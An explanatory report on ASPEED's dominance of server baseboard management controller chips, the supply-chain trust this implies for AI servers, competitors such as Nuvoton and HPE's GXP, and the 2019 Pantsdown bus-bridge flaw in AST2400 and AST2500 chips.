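# ASPEED's Dominance of Server Management Chips and What It Means for Trusting AI Servers

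## What a server management chip does and who builds each part

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the main board of most servers. Administrators use it to monitor, restart, update and control the server remotely, and it keeps working when the server has crashed or is off. ASPEED Technology of Hsinchu, Taiwan, is the world's biggest supplier of BMC chips, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

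The host is the server's main computer, including its processors, memory and operating system. In an AI server, the host drives the accelerators, the costly chips that run the models. Someone who controls the BMC can do most of what a person standing at the machine could do. Anyone who trusts an AI server therefore also trusts the BMC, a much cheaper chip on the same board, and everyone who worked on that chip and its software.

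### Reinstalling a server from another city

Suppose a server in Frankfurt crashes while its operator is in Lisbon. She can't log in over the network as usual, because the operating system has crashed. Instead, she uses a browser to connect to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), which has its own network address and accounts.

The BMC's web page shows what a monitor plugged into the server would show, because the management chip also contains the server's basic graphics adapter. The operator reads the error message, looks through the log of hardware events, and concludes that she has to reinstall the operating system on a clean disk. She picks an installation image from a file share, and the BMC presents it to the host as a USB drive. She sets the host to start from that drive, cycles the power, and completes the installation using a virtual keyboard. The server is back an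 hour later, without anyone in Frankfurt having gone to the rack.

Supermicro, a large US server maker, lists all of these functions for its boards. The general term is out-of-band management, which means controlling a server through a path that bypasses its operating system.

This only works because the BMC relies on little of the host's hardware. It has its own processor, memory and network interface, as Supermicro's *What is a Baseboard Management Controller?* explains. ASPEED sells the processor as part of a system-on-chip (SoC), which combines processor cores, a memory controller, graphics, network and other interfaces. Its AST2600 generation has two ARM cores running at 1.2 GHz, according to ASPEED engineer Chia-Wei Wang in *ARM: dts: aspeed: Add AST2600 SoC support*. That is roughly comparable to a cheap smartphone from 2013. The newer AST2700 has four main cores and two small ones.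 The hardware site ServeTheHome photographed it on a board next to paired firmware storage chips.

Firmware here means the software that runs on the BMC, usually built on Linux. It sits in flash storage on the server board, together with the BMC's accounts and settings. When the operator in Lisbon reinstalls the host, she overwrites the host's disk but leaves the BMC unchanged, so any intruder already in the BMC is still there. In *Lights Out*, a 2026 talk on BMC security, HD Moore recalls an implant in Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) controllers that survived even firmware upgrades by faking them.

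The BMC also has a standby line from the server's power supply, which powers it from the moment someone plugs the server in. It therefore starts first, and an administrator can reach it before any code has run on the host. It stays on after the host shuts down and turns off only when the mains supply is cut.

Some boards give the BMC its own network port, which an operator can connect to a closed management network. On others, the BMC shares the host's network card and cable, so it sits behind access rules written only with the server in mind. As Moore points out, the board's designer makes this choice years before anyone plans the network, though many boards let an administrator change it later.

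### What the BMC can do to the host, and the host to the BMC

Each of the BMC's powers over the host has an ordinary use, which is why makers build them in.

| Power over the host | What an operator does with it | What an intruder in the BMC could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Power on, off and reset; limits on power draw | Restart a hung server, stay within the rack's supply | Stop the server or slow it down |
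| Screen, keyboard and serial console | Read error messages, log in | Watch an administrator's session, type commands |
| Boot media and boot order | Install an operating system | Start the host from the intruder's own system |
| Start-up settings and firmware updates | Apply patches | Switch off protections, plant code beneath the operating system |
| Host memory, on some designs | Load software at boot, rescue data | Read keys and data while the host runs |

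The last row does not hold for every server. On HPE's iLO4 controller, Moore describes a 16-megabyte window through which the BMC can read and write the host's memory without involving the host's software or leaving any sign in the operating system. In 2019, researchers used this access to recover encryption keys from a machine that the NotPetya malware had locked. Other researchers showed similar access on Dell's iDRAC controller that year. Moore rates such access as harder to get on servers with ASPEED chips, because an attacker would first need full control of the BMC and a restart of the host, and the host's own memory protection can still block the attempt.

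Where the BMC can access the host's memory, an intruder gains mostly stealth. Booting the host from other media interrupts its work and leaves a well-encrypted disk unreadable, while reading memory avoids both problems. Memory access could also have legitimate uses. *Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* (2020), a paper on running supercomputers, suggests having the BMC write files into a node's memory during boot, so that users of the node could never fetch the passwords involved.

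The host can also access the BMC through an internal channel, which exists mainly so that an administrator at the machine can set the BMC up. On OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project that several server makers and cloud companies use, anyone with full rights on the host can use this channel to create a BMC account, set its password or install firmware, without knowing any BMC password. A filter can restrict this, but the operator has to turn it on. This is a problem for cloud companies that rent out whole machines, because each customer has full rights on the host and the next customer gets the same BMC. Moore reports that such companies close the channel. On two older generations of ASPEED chips, the host could also read and write the BMC's entire address space. Supermicro acknowledged this in *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities* after the flaw was disclosed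 in 2019.

CISA (2023), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and the National Security Agency warned that operators often overlook passwords, firmware updates and network separation for BMCs. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said that attackers could use the firmware to control a critical server remotely while bypassing the usual security tools. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* notes that administrators run large numbers of servers through BMC management systems. An attacker who takes over one of these systems gains control of all the servers it manages.

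### Six layers from foundry to operator

An "ASPEED server" is a loose expression, because ASPEED makes only part of what runs there. The work passes through these hands, in this order:

1. The chip foundry. ASPEED Technology is a "fabless" company, meaning that it designs chips and leaves their manufacture to others. A foundry could alter the circuit itself. ASPEED might catch a crude alteration by testing finished chips against its design. Server makers and operators have no design to compare with, and would have very little chance.

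2. ASPEED's design. Here ASPEED decides which circuits exist, which of them are active when power arrives, and what permanent start-up code the chip contains. A mistake or a hidden function would be present on every board with that chip, whatever firmware it runs. Outside researchers can buy a board and probe it, and the flaw of 2019 came to light despite being in the silicon. A function that stayed dormant until it received a secret signal would be much harder to find.

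3. ASPEED's reference code. This is the start-up code, drivers and sample settings that ASPEED gives its customers to build firmware from. A change could weaken the start-up checks or leave a dangerous circuit switched on. Some of the code is public, including Wang's contribution for the AST2600, and anyone can read such changes line by line. It is harder for an outsider to learn which version a firmware vendor copied into a product, and what the vendor then altered.

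4. The firmware vendor. The US company AMI sells its MegaRAC firmware to many server makers; others start from OpenBMC. This layer contains the login page, the accounts and the update mechanism, so a change here could decide who gets in. A server maker with the source code can inspect it. Outsiders can take the finished product apart, and they have become good at it: Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, unpacked a complete file system for 33 of those vendors with standard tools, and used several AI models to read the results. He ended up with 123 confirmed findings in BMCs and similar devices.

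5. The server maker. It designs the board, adds functions, sets the first password and signs the final firmware. Moore found that the commands reaching deepest into the host's processor are mostly company additions that go beyond the common standard. The maker could change anything in the firmware. Researchers could find the change by unpacking the published version, but they would miss it if the maker put something different on one customer's machines.

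6. The operator. The company running the data centre chooses passwords, installs updates and decides who can reach the BMC over the network. It can audit its own work, though many operators evidently don't: Moore's scan in 2026 found roughly 83,000 BMCs answering on the public internet. A customer renting the server sees much less. *A Secure Cloud with Minimal Provider Trust* (2019) describes a system in which tenants can inspect the source of the host's start-up firmware and confirm that the machine runs exactly that version, yet BMCs remain on its list of unsolved threats.

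QEMU, a free program that imitates other machines' hardware, supports BMC boards from IBM, Facebook, Inspur and ByteDance, all with ASPEED chips. So American and Chinese companies share the first two layers but differ in the later ones. A bad password rule in IBM's firmware doesn't affect an Inspur server, but an error in a chip they both use would affect both, unless one company's firmware happened to switch off the faulty circuit.

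One advantage of sharing a chip is that more people can check it. QEMU can imitate an AST2600 board, so Moore could start six firmware images from four vendors on an ordinary computer, and that work led him to two of the flaws he found. A market with twenty obscure chips would spread the risk, but fewer people would be able to check each one.

### Root of trust, secure boot and attestation

Looking for changes by hand is slow and reveals little about what a particular server is running today. Chip designers have built in three connected mechanisms to check this.

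A root of trust is the component that everyone has to assume is correct, and checks on all other firmware start from it. It is often a short piece of start-up code that nobody can alter after manufacture. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes how such code checks the next piece of code before passing control to it.

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each piece of code runs only if its digital signature is valid. The machine checks the signatures itself and does not need to report the result to anyone outside. A valid signature shows only that the holder of the signing key approved the code, so a flawed release from the server maker still passes.

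Attestation is a signed report from a device stating which firmware it started with. The device computes a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and sends the hash to a remote verifier, which compares it with a known-good value. *SEDAT* (2021), a paper on checking remote devices, calls this value the "golden measurement". If the value comes from the server maker, attestation can reveal that an intruder replaced the maker's firmware, but not that the maker put something bad in the original.

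Both mechanisms therefore protect best against tampering late in the chain, after the maker has signed. They protect least against the foundry and ASPEED's own design when the root of trust is in the ASPEED chip, because the chip is then checking itself. Supermicro offers a hardware root of trust only on boards with the AST2600, so its older ASPEED boards don't have one.

### Three kinds of dependence

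A buyer who relies on ASPEED, or on any widely used supplier in the chain, runs three risks that call for different remedies.

A shared flaw is one mistake that affects many servers because they have a layer in common. How far the flaw spreads and how hard it is to repair depend on the layer. A vendor can correct firmware with an update, but a mistake in silicon stays in the chip, and firmware can at best block access to it. Shared flaws can also occur without a shared supplier. In 2026, runZero, the security company that Moore heads, found new vulnerabilities in eight BMC implementations, including OpenBMC, AMI MegaRAC, Dell iDRAC and HPE iLO.

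If the supply of BMCs halts, servers already in use keep running, but makers can't finish new ones, and a missing BMC can hold up a machine whose other parts cost vastly more. The cause might be an earthquake, a blockade, an export ban or too many orders. ASPEED's chairman, Chris Lin, said in June 2026 that the company's main limit was capacity in its supply chain rather than demand, according to *Aspeed sees 2027 demand surge as agentic AI tightens supply chain capacity* (Chen, 2026). By December the company was stocking materials early and working more closely with its manufacturing partners to secure capacity, according to *BMC需求勁揚 信驊卡位封測產能、提前備料* (DIGITIMES, 2026). A halt could therefore begin at an ASPEED supplier that no server buyer deals with.

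Deliberate misuse means that a supplier uses its position against its customers, either by choice or on the orders of a government with power over it. The supplier could hide a function in the chip, issue a signed but malicious update, or quietly leave a known flaw unfixed. Which government could give the order depends on the layer, because ASPEED is in Taiwan, AMI is in the United States, and Inspur is in China. A careful supplier would try to make the result look like an ordinary bug, which would not be hard, since a single research project turned up more than a hundred ordinary bugs.

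## 2004 to 2026: how ASPEED came to supply most management chips, and who does not use them

Chris Lin founded ASPEED in November 2004, after eleven years in the graphics-chip business. He had joined Silicon Integrated Systems, a Taiwanese chip designer, in 1993 and built a multimedia research team there, according to SEMICON Taiwan's short biography *Chris Lin*. In 2003 he led the spin-off of XGI Technology, which designed graphics processors in a market that Nvidia and ATI already dominated. He ran XGI for about a year before turning to server management.

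Lin told the Taipei Times that Quanta, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, inspired him, and that it made the world's first BMC in 2004. The 2004 claim can't be literally right, because in 1998 Intel, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and NEC had already published a common standard for such controllers, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI). Quanta now builds servers for Nvidia and is still one of ASPEED's biggest customers.

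### Graphics, console and management on one chip

A server needs a display output even if nobody plugs in a monitor, because start-up errors appear there. A server maker who also wanted remote control had to add a management processor and a way to capture the picture and send it over the network. The server also needed a "Super I/O" chip to handle slow connections such as serial ports. Each extra part cost money and took up board space.

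Putting the graphics adapter and the remote console on the same chip saves space. It also means the console hardware doesn't have to capture the adapter's output signal and turn it back into data, as it does when the adapter is a separate chip. Instead, the host writes the picture into memory that the BMC can read directly, and the BMC compresses it and sends it to the administrator's browser. Moore's 2026 slides list the graphics memory, which is shared for this purpose, among the areas that the host and BMC share. A decade of graphics work was useful background for a designer of such a chip. According to Lin, ASPEED's small single chip gradually replaced bulky, expensive predecessors.

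Integration alone doesn't explain why ASPEED won, because a rival offered it too. Emulex, a US maker of storage and network adapters, sold a BMC line called Pilot. Broadcom's *Integrated Baseboard Management Controller, Pilot 3* advertises management, Super I/O, graphics and remote console on a single chip, and gives cost savings as the reason to buy it.

Firmware probably helped ASPEED more. ASPEED Technology's *About ASPEED* dates the company's software partnerships with AMI and with ATEN, a Taiwanese maker of remote-console equipment, to 2005. ASPEED delivered its first mass-production shipment in 2006 and allied with Avocent, another remote-console company, the same year. So a server maker considering this unknown supplier could get firmware from an established company almost from the start. One result of the ATEN partnership is still visible on Supermicro's X11 boards, where Moore's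 scanning tool identifies the BMC as an ASPEED AST2500 running ATEN firmware.

### The Pilot purchase of 2016

Avago, a chip company later renamed Broadcom, bought Emulex in 2015 for $606 million, according to StorageNewsletter's *Avago Acquiring Emulex for $606 Million*. Emulex had annual revenue of about $400 million at the time. Judging by Pilot's sale price a year later, nearly all of that revenue must have come from other products.

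In 2016, ASPEED agreed to pay US$30 million for the Pilot business, the product line most similar to its own. The price was about 5% of what Avago had paid for all of Emulex. Shen (2016) reported in *Server management SoC provider Aspeed to see revenues grow 25-30% in 2016* that US$11.386 million of the payment was in cash and the rest in ASPEED shares. Lin expected to complete the deal that September.

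He also expected ASPEED to ship 4.5 million server chips in 2016, up 28.6% from the year before, which implies about 3.5 million in 2015. Server makers worldwide were then shipping about 10 or 11 million machines a year. With one BMC in each, ASPEED's share after the purchase would have been a little over 40%. ASPEED Technology credits the purchase with making it the world's largest supplier of BMC chips, which is consistent with this estimate. Its reported share in 2024 was 70%, so much of the growth must have come later, unless the two figures count very different things.

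The purchase also left fewer competing suppliers. *BMC 기술 동향 분석*, a Korean survey of BMC technology, covered four chip makers: Emulex, Nuvoton, ASPEED and Renesas. After 2016 ASPEED owned two of those four product lines. It kept selling Pilot chips, and ASPEED Technology's *Server Management* still presents the Pilot 4 as a product. Although ASPEED sells both, Pilot chips have a different design from the AST series, so a flaw in one need not exist in the other.

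### From AST2400 to AST2700

Early on, ASPEED brought out a new generation every year or two. The pace then slowed.

| Generation | Introduced | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| AST2000 | 2005 | First generation; volume shipments from 2006 |
| AST2400 | 2012 | Fifth generation |
| AST2500 | 2014 | Sixth generation; used on Supermicro X11 |
| AST2600 | 2019 | Three Arm cores, two of them main cores; used on Supermicro H13 |
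| AST2700 | 2024 | Made by TSMC on a 12-nanometre process; volume production planned for early 2026 |

ASPEED went through six chip generations between 2005 and 2014, then took five years to reach the AST2600 and another five to show the AST2700. A server maker that started a design in 2018 and wanted an AST-series chip had to use one introduced in 2014, and the finished server might run until the mid-2020s. Buyers of older servers therefore can't reliably judge the management chip's age from the purchase date.

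New generations also arrive slowly because they depend on other companies' schedules. ServeTheHome's *Aspeed AST2600 Launched as Your Next-Gen BMC* predicted that the AST2600 would spread with the servers of 2020, when Intel was due to release new platforms. ASPEED told the Taipei Times in 2025 that volume production of the AST2700 would begin in the first quarter of 2026, more than a year and a half after it unveiled the chip. ServeTheHome expected the AST2700 to be more common in servers with PCIe Gen6, the next version of the standard connection between a processor and its accelerators. Many AI servers running at the end of 2026 must therefore still have the AST2600 or something older.

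### Why the position lasts

The small size of the market deters competitors, despite ASPEED's gross margins of about 64% in 2024. ASPEED's revenue that year was NT$6.46 billion, or about US$200 million. Lin said that BMCs would make up 80% of revenue in 2025; applying that proportion to 2024 gives about US$160 million in BMC sales. If the 70% share refers to revenue, the world market for bought-in BMC chips was then worth about US$230 million. By comparison, the world spent $82.2 billion on servers in the last quarter of 2024 alone, according to Seminara and Fernandez (2026), analysts at the market research firm IDC.

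A newcomer that took a tenth of that market would earn US$23 million a year before costs. Designing a chip for a modern process can easily cost more than that, and the newcomer would have to spend the money years before its first order. A large chip company could afford this but has better uses for its engineers. ASPEED could live on the business because it was tiny, with 124 employees in December 2024, according to Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Investor presentation summary* (2026).

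This barrier is getting lower as AI spending enlarges the market. The market was too small to be worth competing for in 2016, but it may be large enough in 2027. Lin said in September 2026 that orders for 2027 already exceeded the revenue he expected for all of 2026 (Han, 2026, *AI demand gives Aspeed visibility into 2027 as supply constraints ease*).

Customers also have little reason to switch. The BMC is connected to power supplies, fans, temperature sensors and the host's start-up memory, so a server maker who changes it has to test the whole machine again. The maker's own customers then repeat much of that testing before they accept the server in their data centres. Saving a few dollars on the chip won't pay for this testing. Lin says Nvidia regards the ASPEED chip as essential but "inexpensive", so a customer gains little by bargaining hard over its price.

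A server maker can most easily switch management chips when it adopts a new processor, because it has to redesign the board anyway. Even then, processor makers influence the choice. Intel and AMD design sample boards, called reference boards, for their new processors, and server makers copy large parts of them. If the reference board has an ASPEED chip, a maker that wants a different one has to redesign the surrounding circuits and find any problems itself. Intel also had a financial tie to ASPEED through its investment arm, Intel Capital, which invested in the company in 2011. The two companies evidently knew each other well, though the investment doesn't show that Intel favoured ASPEED on its boards.

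Even HPE, which designs its own chip, rarely changes it. HPE engineer Nick Hawkins (2022), in *[PATCH v5 01/11] aach*, a proposed addition to Linux, wrote that such a chip traditionally lasts several server generations.

Firmware also makes it harder to switch from ASPEED. The six images that Moore ran on an emulated AST2600 board give some idea of how much finished software exists for this one chip. Moving to another chip requires new start-up code and drivers, and developers have to work out again which pin controls which fan. Work can remain even after the main system runs. Developers brought OpenBMC to the HPE chip in HPE's DL360 Gen10 server, but the OpenBMC documentation restricts the result to experimental use because the fan settings are incomplete.

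OpenBMC could still weaken this form of lock-in. A company that maintains its own OpenBMC version can reuse the login page, the accounts and most of the management functions on a new chip, and rewrite only the parts closest to the hardware. Moore thinks OpenBMC is probably the future, and names Supermicro, Dell, Nvidia and the Chinese maker H3C among the companies that use it. ASPEED has offered OpenBMC-compatible software since 2017, and the project helps ASPEED too as long as most OpenBMC developers test on its chips.

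The hardware is also becoming easier to swap. In many newer designs, the BMC sits on a small plug-in card that follows the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) standard. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on adding verification hardware to AI systems, points out that an operator can replace such a card without replacing the main board. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators, uses a slightly smaller card with the same electrical connections. In principle, a server maker could offer an ASPEED card and a Nuvoton card for the same server. It would still need two sets of firmware, and most buyers would have no reason to pay for the second.

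Location may also have helped. According to an investor text on MarketScreener, Taiwanese suppliers design and manufacture over 80% of the world's server motherboards. The text is promotional and gives no source, so the figure may be unreliable. A supplier in Hsinchu can visit Quanta's engineers the same afternoon, which helps when a new board won't start.

### What the 70% counts

The Taipei Times reported in November 2024 that ASPEED had 70% of the world's BMC market. It did not specify whether this was a share of chips sold or of revenue, or whether the market included chips that server makers design for themselves. It also cited no analyst or company document for the figure.

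Suppose server makers install 100 management chips, of which ten are in-house designs like HPE's. If ASPEED's 70% share counts only chips sold on the open market, it supplies 63 of the 100. If the share also counts in-house chips, ASPEED supplies 70, or nearly 78% of the open market. ASPEED is by far the largest supplier either way, but estimates of how many new servers a flaw in its chips could reach would differ by 7% of all new management chips.

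Units and revenue can diverge too. A supplier that sells mostly new, expensive chips has a higher share of revenue than of units.

A supplier's share of chips can also differ from its share of servers. An ordinary server has one main BMC, but an Nvidia rack can have several per server, on different boards. If ASPEED sold 72 chips for an AI rack with 18 servers and Nuvoton sold 72 for 72 ordinary servers, their unit shares would be equal, although four times as many servers would use Nuvoton. As more of the chips sold go into AI racks, unit share becomes a less reliable measure of how many servers depend on ASPEED.

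Statements from 2026 give ASPEED's rank but not its market share. In an August announcement, ASPEED Technology (2026) called itself the global leader in BMCs. Quartr summaries dated May 2026 also rank it first, but they draw on older presentations, including one with a staff count from November 2023. The 70% figure is from 2024, so quoting it as the current share is a guess. It may be a good guess, since nothing reported in 2026 suggests that ASPEED has lost its lead.

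### Dell and HPE

Dell and HPE are large exceptions to ASPEED's dominance, at least for the main controller in their standard servers. Together they took 13.1% of the world's server revenue in the last quarter of 2025, or about $16.4 billion, according to Seminara and Fernandez. The trade press can give the impression that everyone uses ASPEED; ServeTheHome, for instance, wrote in 2025 that these chips go into almost every server.

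In a contribution to Linux from HPE, Hawkins described the GXP as HPE's own BMC chip, used in most of its Generation 10 servers. Another HPE contribution, *[PATCH] [v3] arch*, lists more machines, including all ProLiant and Synergy machines and many of the Apollo and Superdome lines. ProLiant is HPE's standard server family, and iLO is its controller. OpenBMC's documentation also calls the GXP a custom chip and says HPE designed it to run only firmware released by HPE. One reason a large maker might accept the cost of its own chip is that it can then decide what firmware the hardware will run.

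The list includes "many" Apollo and Superdome machines, which implies that some use something else. It doesn't include Cray, the supercomputer maker that HPE bought in 2019. So a government that buys an HPE Cray machine for AI research can't assume that it has the GXP or that it lacks an ASPEED chip.

The evidence that Dell does not use ASPEED's chips is indirect but fairly strong. Moore took the firmware from iDRAC 10, the newest version of Dell's iDRAC he examined, and ran it in QEMU on an emulated board with the NPCM845, a chip from the Taiwanese company Nuvoton. Both the kernel and the ordinary programs started. Moore put the result at 90% of the full hardware, with the help of "shims", small substitutes for parts the emulation lacked.

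This kind of test is good evidence of the intended chip because the lowest layer of firmware is written for timers, a memory controller and a serial port at particular addresses. On a chip with a different layout, it normally stops very early, often before printing a single line. Firmware that gets as far as iDRAC10 did was almost certainly built for the NPCM845 or a close relative. Moore's slides don't include a Dell parts list or a photograph of the chip on a Dell board, so it remains an inference that Dell uses the NPCM845 in iDRAC10. The inference doesn't extend to iDRAC9 and earlier versions, which may have different chips.

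HPE's ProLiant servers do not use an ASPEED chip as their main BMC, and Dell's iDRAC10 very probably does not use one either, contrary to the common claim that both companies depend on ASPEED. But both also sell AI servers with Nvidia accelerator boards, which can have their own management controllers. A Dell AI server could therefore have a Nuvoton chip as its main BMC and an ASPEED chip on the accelerator board. Even without a shared chip, a mistake in OpenBMC code can affect both Dell and Supermicro, an ASPEED customer, if both use that code.

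### Which server lines use which chip

The table covers the main controller unless it states otherwise. "Unknown" means that the evidence behind this table does not identify the chip.

| Server line | Management chip | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro X11 | ASPEED AST2500 | Moore's tests |
| Supermicro H13 | ASPEED AST2600 | Moore's tests |
| Lenovo (XCC controller) | Unknown | Lenovo gave ASPEED an innovation award in 2019, so it is probably a customer for some products |
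| Dell iDRAC10 | Probably Nuvoton NPCM845 | Firmware runs on an emulated board |
| Dell iDRAC9 and earlier | Unknown | |
| HPE ProLiant Gen10 and Synergy | HPE's own GXP | HPE's Linux contributions |
| HPE Apollo and Superdome | GXP in many, others unknown | HPE's Linux contributions |
| HPE ProLiant generations launched after 2022 | Unknown; GXP possible | HPE keeps a chip for several generations |
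| HPE Cray | Unknown | Absent from HPE's list |
| Nvidia DGX | Unknown | |
| Nvidia HGX H100 systems | ASPEED in at least some; generation unknown | ASPEED's statements to the Taipei Times |
| Nvidia GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | ASPEED in at least some positions; generation unknown | ASPEED's statements to the Taipei Times |
| Meta | ASPEED on some boards | QEMU's board models |
| Microsoft | Unknown | |
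| Google | Unknown | |
| Huawei iBMC | HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary | Moore |

The Nvidia rows are less certain than they look. ASPEED has told the Taipei Times how many BMCs an Nvidia rack needs, and the newspaper describes it as a supplier for Nvidia-based servers, but neither statement shows that every BMC in the rack is ASPEED's. Nvidia also sells accelerators to many server makers, who may design the surrounding boards differently, so two machines with the same Nvidia chips may well have different management chips.

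The gaps for Microsoft and Google are important, even though they affect only a few rows of the table. In the last quarter of 2025, 53.2% of server revenue went to manufacturers such as Quanta that sell directly to large customers, a category IDC calls "ODM Direct". Cloud companies are the main buyers. They often specify the board themselves and can choose the management chip for each design. Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and HPE together accounted for about half as much revenue. The chip is hardest to identify from outside in the cloud companies' part of the market, so a customer who rents AI servers from one would have to ask which chip a particular machine uses.

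Buyers of branded servers need to ask about a specific model and the management chip on each of its boards, including the accelerator board. HPE's ProLiant and Cray servers may differ in whether they use ASPEED chips, and Supermicro's servers use at least two generations of them.

### Nuvoton

HPE designed the GXP for its own servers. Server makers that buy management chips from a company other than ASPEED mostly buy them from Nuvoton, which the Taiwanese memory maker Winbond spun off in 2008. The MarketScreener text calls Nuvoton ASPEED's only remaining competitor, which is nearly true for American and European server makers but leaves out Huawei's chips and other Chinese designs.

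If the inference about iDRAC10 is right, Nuvoton supplies Dell, the world's largest seller of branded servers. That would make Nuvoton a proven high-volume supplier, which matters to anyone thinking of switching from ASPEED. Liu (2026) reports in *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join* that the company expects its BMC business to grow faster in 2027 than in 2026, with cloud providers and startups among its new customers. The report doesn't name the cloud providers.

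Nuvoton is an alternative for buyers who worry about a design mistake in ASPEED's chips, because the two companies design their chips separately. It helps much less with the risk of a disruption in Taiwan. Both companies have their headquarters in Hsinchu, and an earthquake or blockade that stopped deliveries from one would very likely stop them from the other.

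## 2019: a flaw built into two generations of ASPEED chips

IBM engineers found a weakness in the silicon of ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips that let software on the host server read and change the BMC's entire memory without a password. Having a second chip supplier would guard against this sort of problem. MITRE (2019), the US non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue of security flaws, published the weakness on 22 January 2019 as CVE-2019-6260. The finders nicknamed it "Pantsdown" because they felt they had caught much of the industry with its pants down.

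*CVE-2019-6260* (Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues, 2019) reports that an intruder on the host could copy the BMC's firmware, replace it with an altered version, or stop the BMC's processor until someone cut the mains power. The intruder could also change the administrator's password in the BMC's working memory, so that every later login accepted the new one. Replacing the firmware takes the BMC offline for a while, which an attentive operator might notice, but editing its memory doesn't take it offline. As Moore points out, the intruder needs no BMC account, opens no session and sends nothing over the management network, so the attack wouldn't appear in the usual login records.

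### What a bus bridge does

The parts of a system-on-chip, called blocks, exchange data over shared wiring called a bus. Each bus has its own protocol. The engineering company Antmicro (2022) explains that blocks with different origins often use different protocols. Designers connect these blocks with bridges that translate between the protocols.

The main bus inside these ASPEED chips follows the AHB (Advanced High-performance Bus) standard. The host reaches the chip over two other buses: PCIe, which the graphics adapter uses, and LPC (Low Pin Count), a slow bus for serial ports and similar old devices.

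Everything on the internal bus has an address. One range of addresses leads to the BMC's working memory, another to the flash storage that contains its firmware, and others to switches that turn circuits on and off. A bridge from LPC or PCIe to AHB lets the host send requests to these addresses, and the memory controller handles them exactly as it handles requests from the BMC's processor.

Passwords don't stop requests made through the bridge, because accounts and permissions exist only in the Linux system that runs on the BMC's processor, and those requests bypass Linux.

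ASPEED had ordinary reasons for building these bridges. Engineers need a way to load the first firmware onto a new board, whose flash is empty, or to rescue a BMC that a bad version has left unable to start. Other customers want the chip only for its graphics and serial ports, so they install no BMC firmware and let the host drive the hardware. According to the description that comes with *culvert*, a free tool for testing the bridges, the AST2400 and AST2500 power up with the bridges open to support both uses, although most servers do run BMC firmware. Firmware developers therefore have to close the bridges themselves.

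ASPEED described the main bridges in section 1.9 of its programming guide for the AST2500, so they are poor evidence of a deliberate backdoor, even though developers later called them "backdoor interfaces" in their patches. ASPEED's mistake was leaving the bridges open by default. It could have kept them closed until someone set a jumper on the board, which would have taken developers a few seconds.

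### The eight cases

The CVE entry covers eight cases, two of which concern the same bridge. In the table, "cold start" means a start after a complete loss of power, and the risk ratings come from Jeffery and colleagues.

| Case | Route | On at cold start? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLPC2AHB, part I | LPC bus, reading and writing | Yes | High |
| iLPC2AHB, part II | LPC bus, reading only, after the obvious fix | Yes | High |
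| PCIe VGA P2A | Graphics adapter | Yes | Medium |
| X-DMA | Memory-transfer engine | Yes | High on AST2400, low on AST2500 |
| Debug UART | Serial port on the board | Yes | Low |
| LPC2AHB | LPC bus, addresses chosen by the BMC | No | Low |
| PCIe BMC P2A | Separate PCIe device | No | Low |
| Watchdog | Restart of the BMC | Always available | Low |

The iLPC2AHB bridge belongs to the chip's Super I/O block, which the host uses to set up its serial ports. Some server designs used the bridge deliberately. The chip has a setting meant to close the bridge, but it only blocks writing. The host can still read the BMC's whole address space, and the people who found the flaw expected few developers to know this. To block reading as well, the firmware has to cut the host off from the entire Super I/O block. The host then can't configure its serial ports, its wake-up events, some general-purpose pins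 or a mailbox for messages to the BMC. A maker that needs any of these has to redesign that part of the server or leave the BMC readable.

The graphics bridge gives the host a 64-kilobyte window that it can slide across the BMC's address space. Firmware can close the bridge or restrict writing to certain large regions. Some makers already knew about the bridge and had closed it, but others found that closing it would break existing software. GIGABYTE's *ASPEED AST2400 & AST2500 Security Vunerabilities (CVE-2019-6260)* (2019) warned that Debian 8, Red Hat 7.3 and CentOS 6.9 would no longer install on servers with the patched firmware unless customers started the installer with an extra option. The standard graphics driver in those older Linux versions used the bridge to draw the screen.

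X-DMA is an engine that copies data between the host and the BMC without tying up a processor. Firmware can limit it to the part of memory reserved for graphics. The host needs to reach that part anyway, so the limit has little downside.

The debug UART is a serial port for engineers. Anyone who connects to it and enters a fixed password gets direct access to the internal bus. The host can't reach this port. It becomes a danger in the unusual case where the operator has wired it to a serial concentrator, a device that makes many serial ports available over a network. If the port is turned off, developers lose a good repair tool.

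The LPC2AHB and PCIe BMC bridges are off until firmware turns them on. LPC2AHB had a legitimate use in IBM's POWER servers, where the host read its own start-up firmware through it. The PCIe BMC bridge opens only small, fixed windows onto parts of the chip. A maker that uses neither bridge can leave both off without losing any function.

The watchdog is a timer that restarts the BMC if it hangs. Firmware can choose a full reset or a milder one. The full reset reopens every bridge that is open at cold start, and each stays open until the firmware closes it again. This hardly matters when someone plugs in the server, because the BMC starts before the host. But the BMC can also restart while the host is running, and host software can usually trigger that restart. Makers need the watchdog, so the remedy is to use the milder reset.

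### ASPEED's start-up code

The two ratings for X-DMA come from a difference in software. ASPEED's reference code includes a version of U-Boot, an open-source program that configures the chip before Linux starts. On the AST2500, this code limited the X-DMA engine to graphics memory, but on the AST2400 it set no such limit, so the host could reach all of the BMC's working memory.

A server maker that used the AST2400 code unchanged therefore shipped an exposed server through no error of its own. Someone at ASPEED evidently saw the problem before finishing the AST2500 version, yet the AST2400 version still had no limit when the IBM engineers examined it, seven years after ASPEED introduced the chip.

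OpenBMC had a similar problem with its own start-up code. Joseph Reynolds announced the project's security advisory at the end of January 2019 (*CVE 2019-6260*, 2019), and developers had a U-Boot patch that closed the bridges, but it applied to an older branch of the code. A newer branch closed the equivalent interfaces on the AST2600 but left them open on the two older chips. Zev Weiss adapted the patch for that branch more than three years after the advisory (*aspeed*, 2022), and Joel Stanley added the fix to OpenBMC on 9 May 2022 (*u-boot-aspeed*, 2022).

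Until then, anyone who built AST2500 firmware from the newer branch had to know about the 2019 flaw and close the bridges by hand. The branch lacked the earlier fix, though developers tend to assume that newer code includes older security fixes. It is unclear how many products the missing fix affected.

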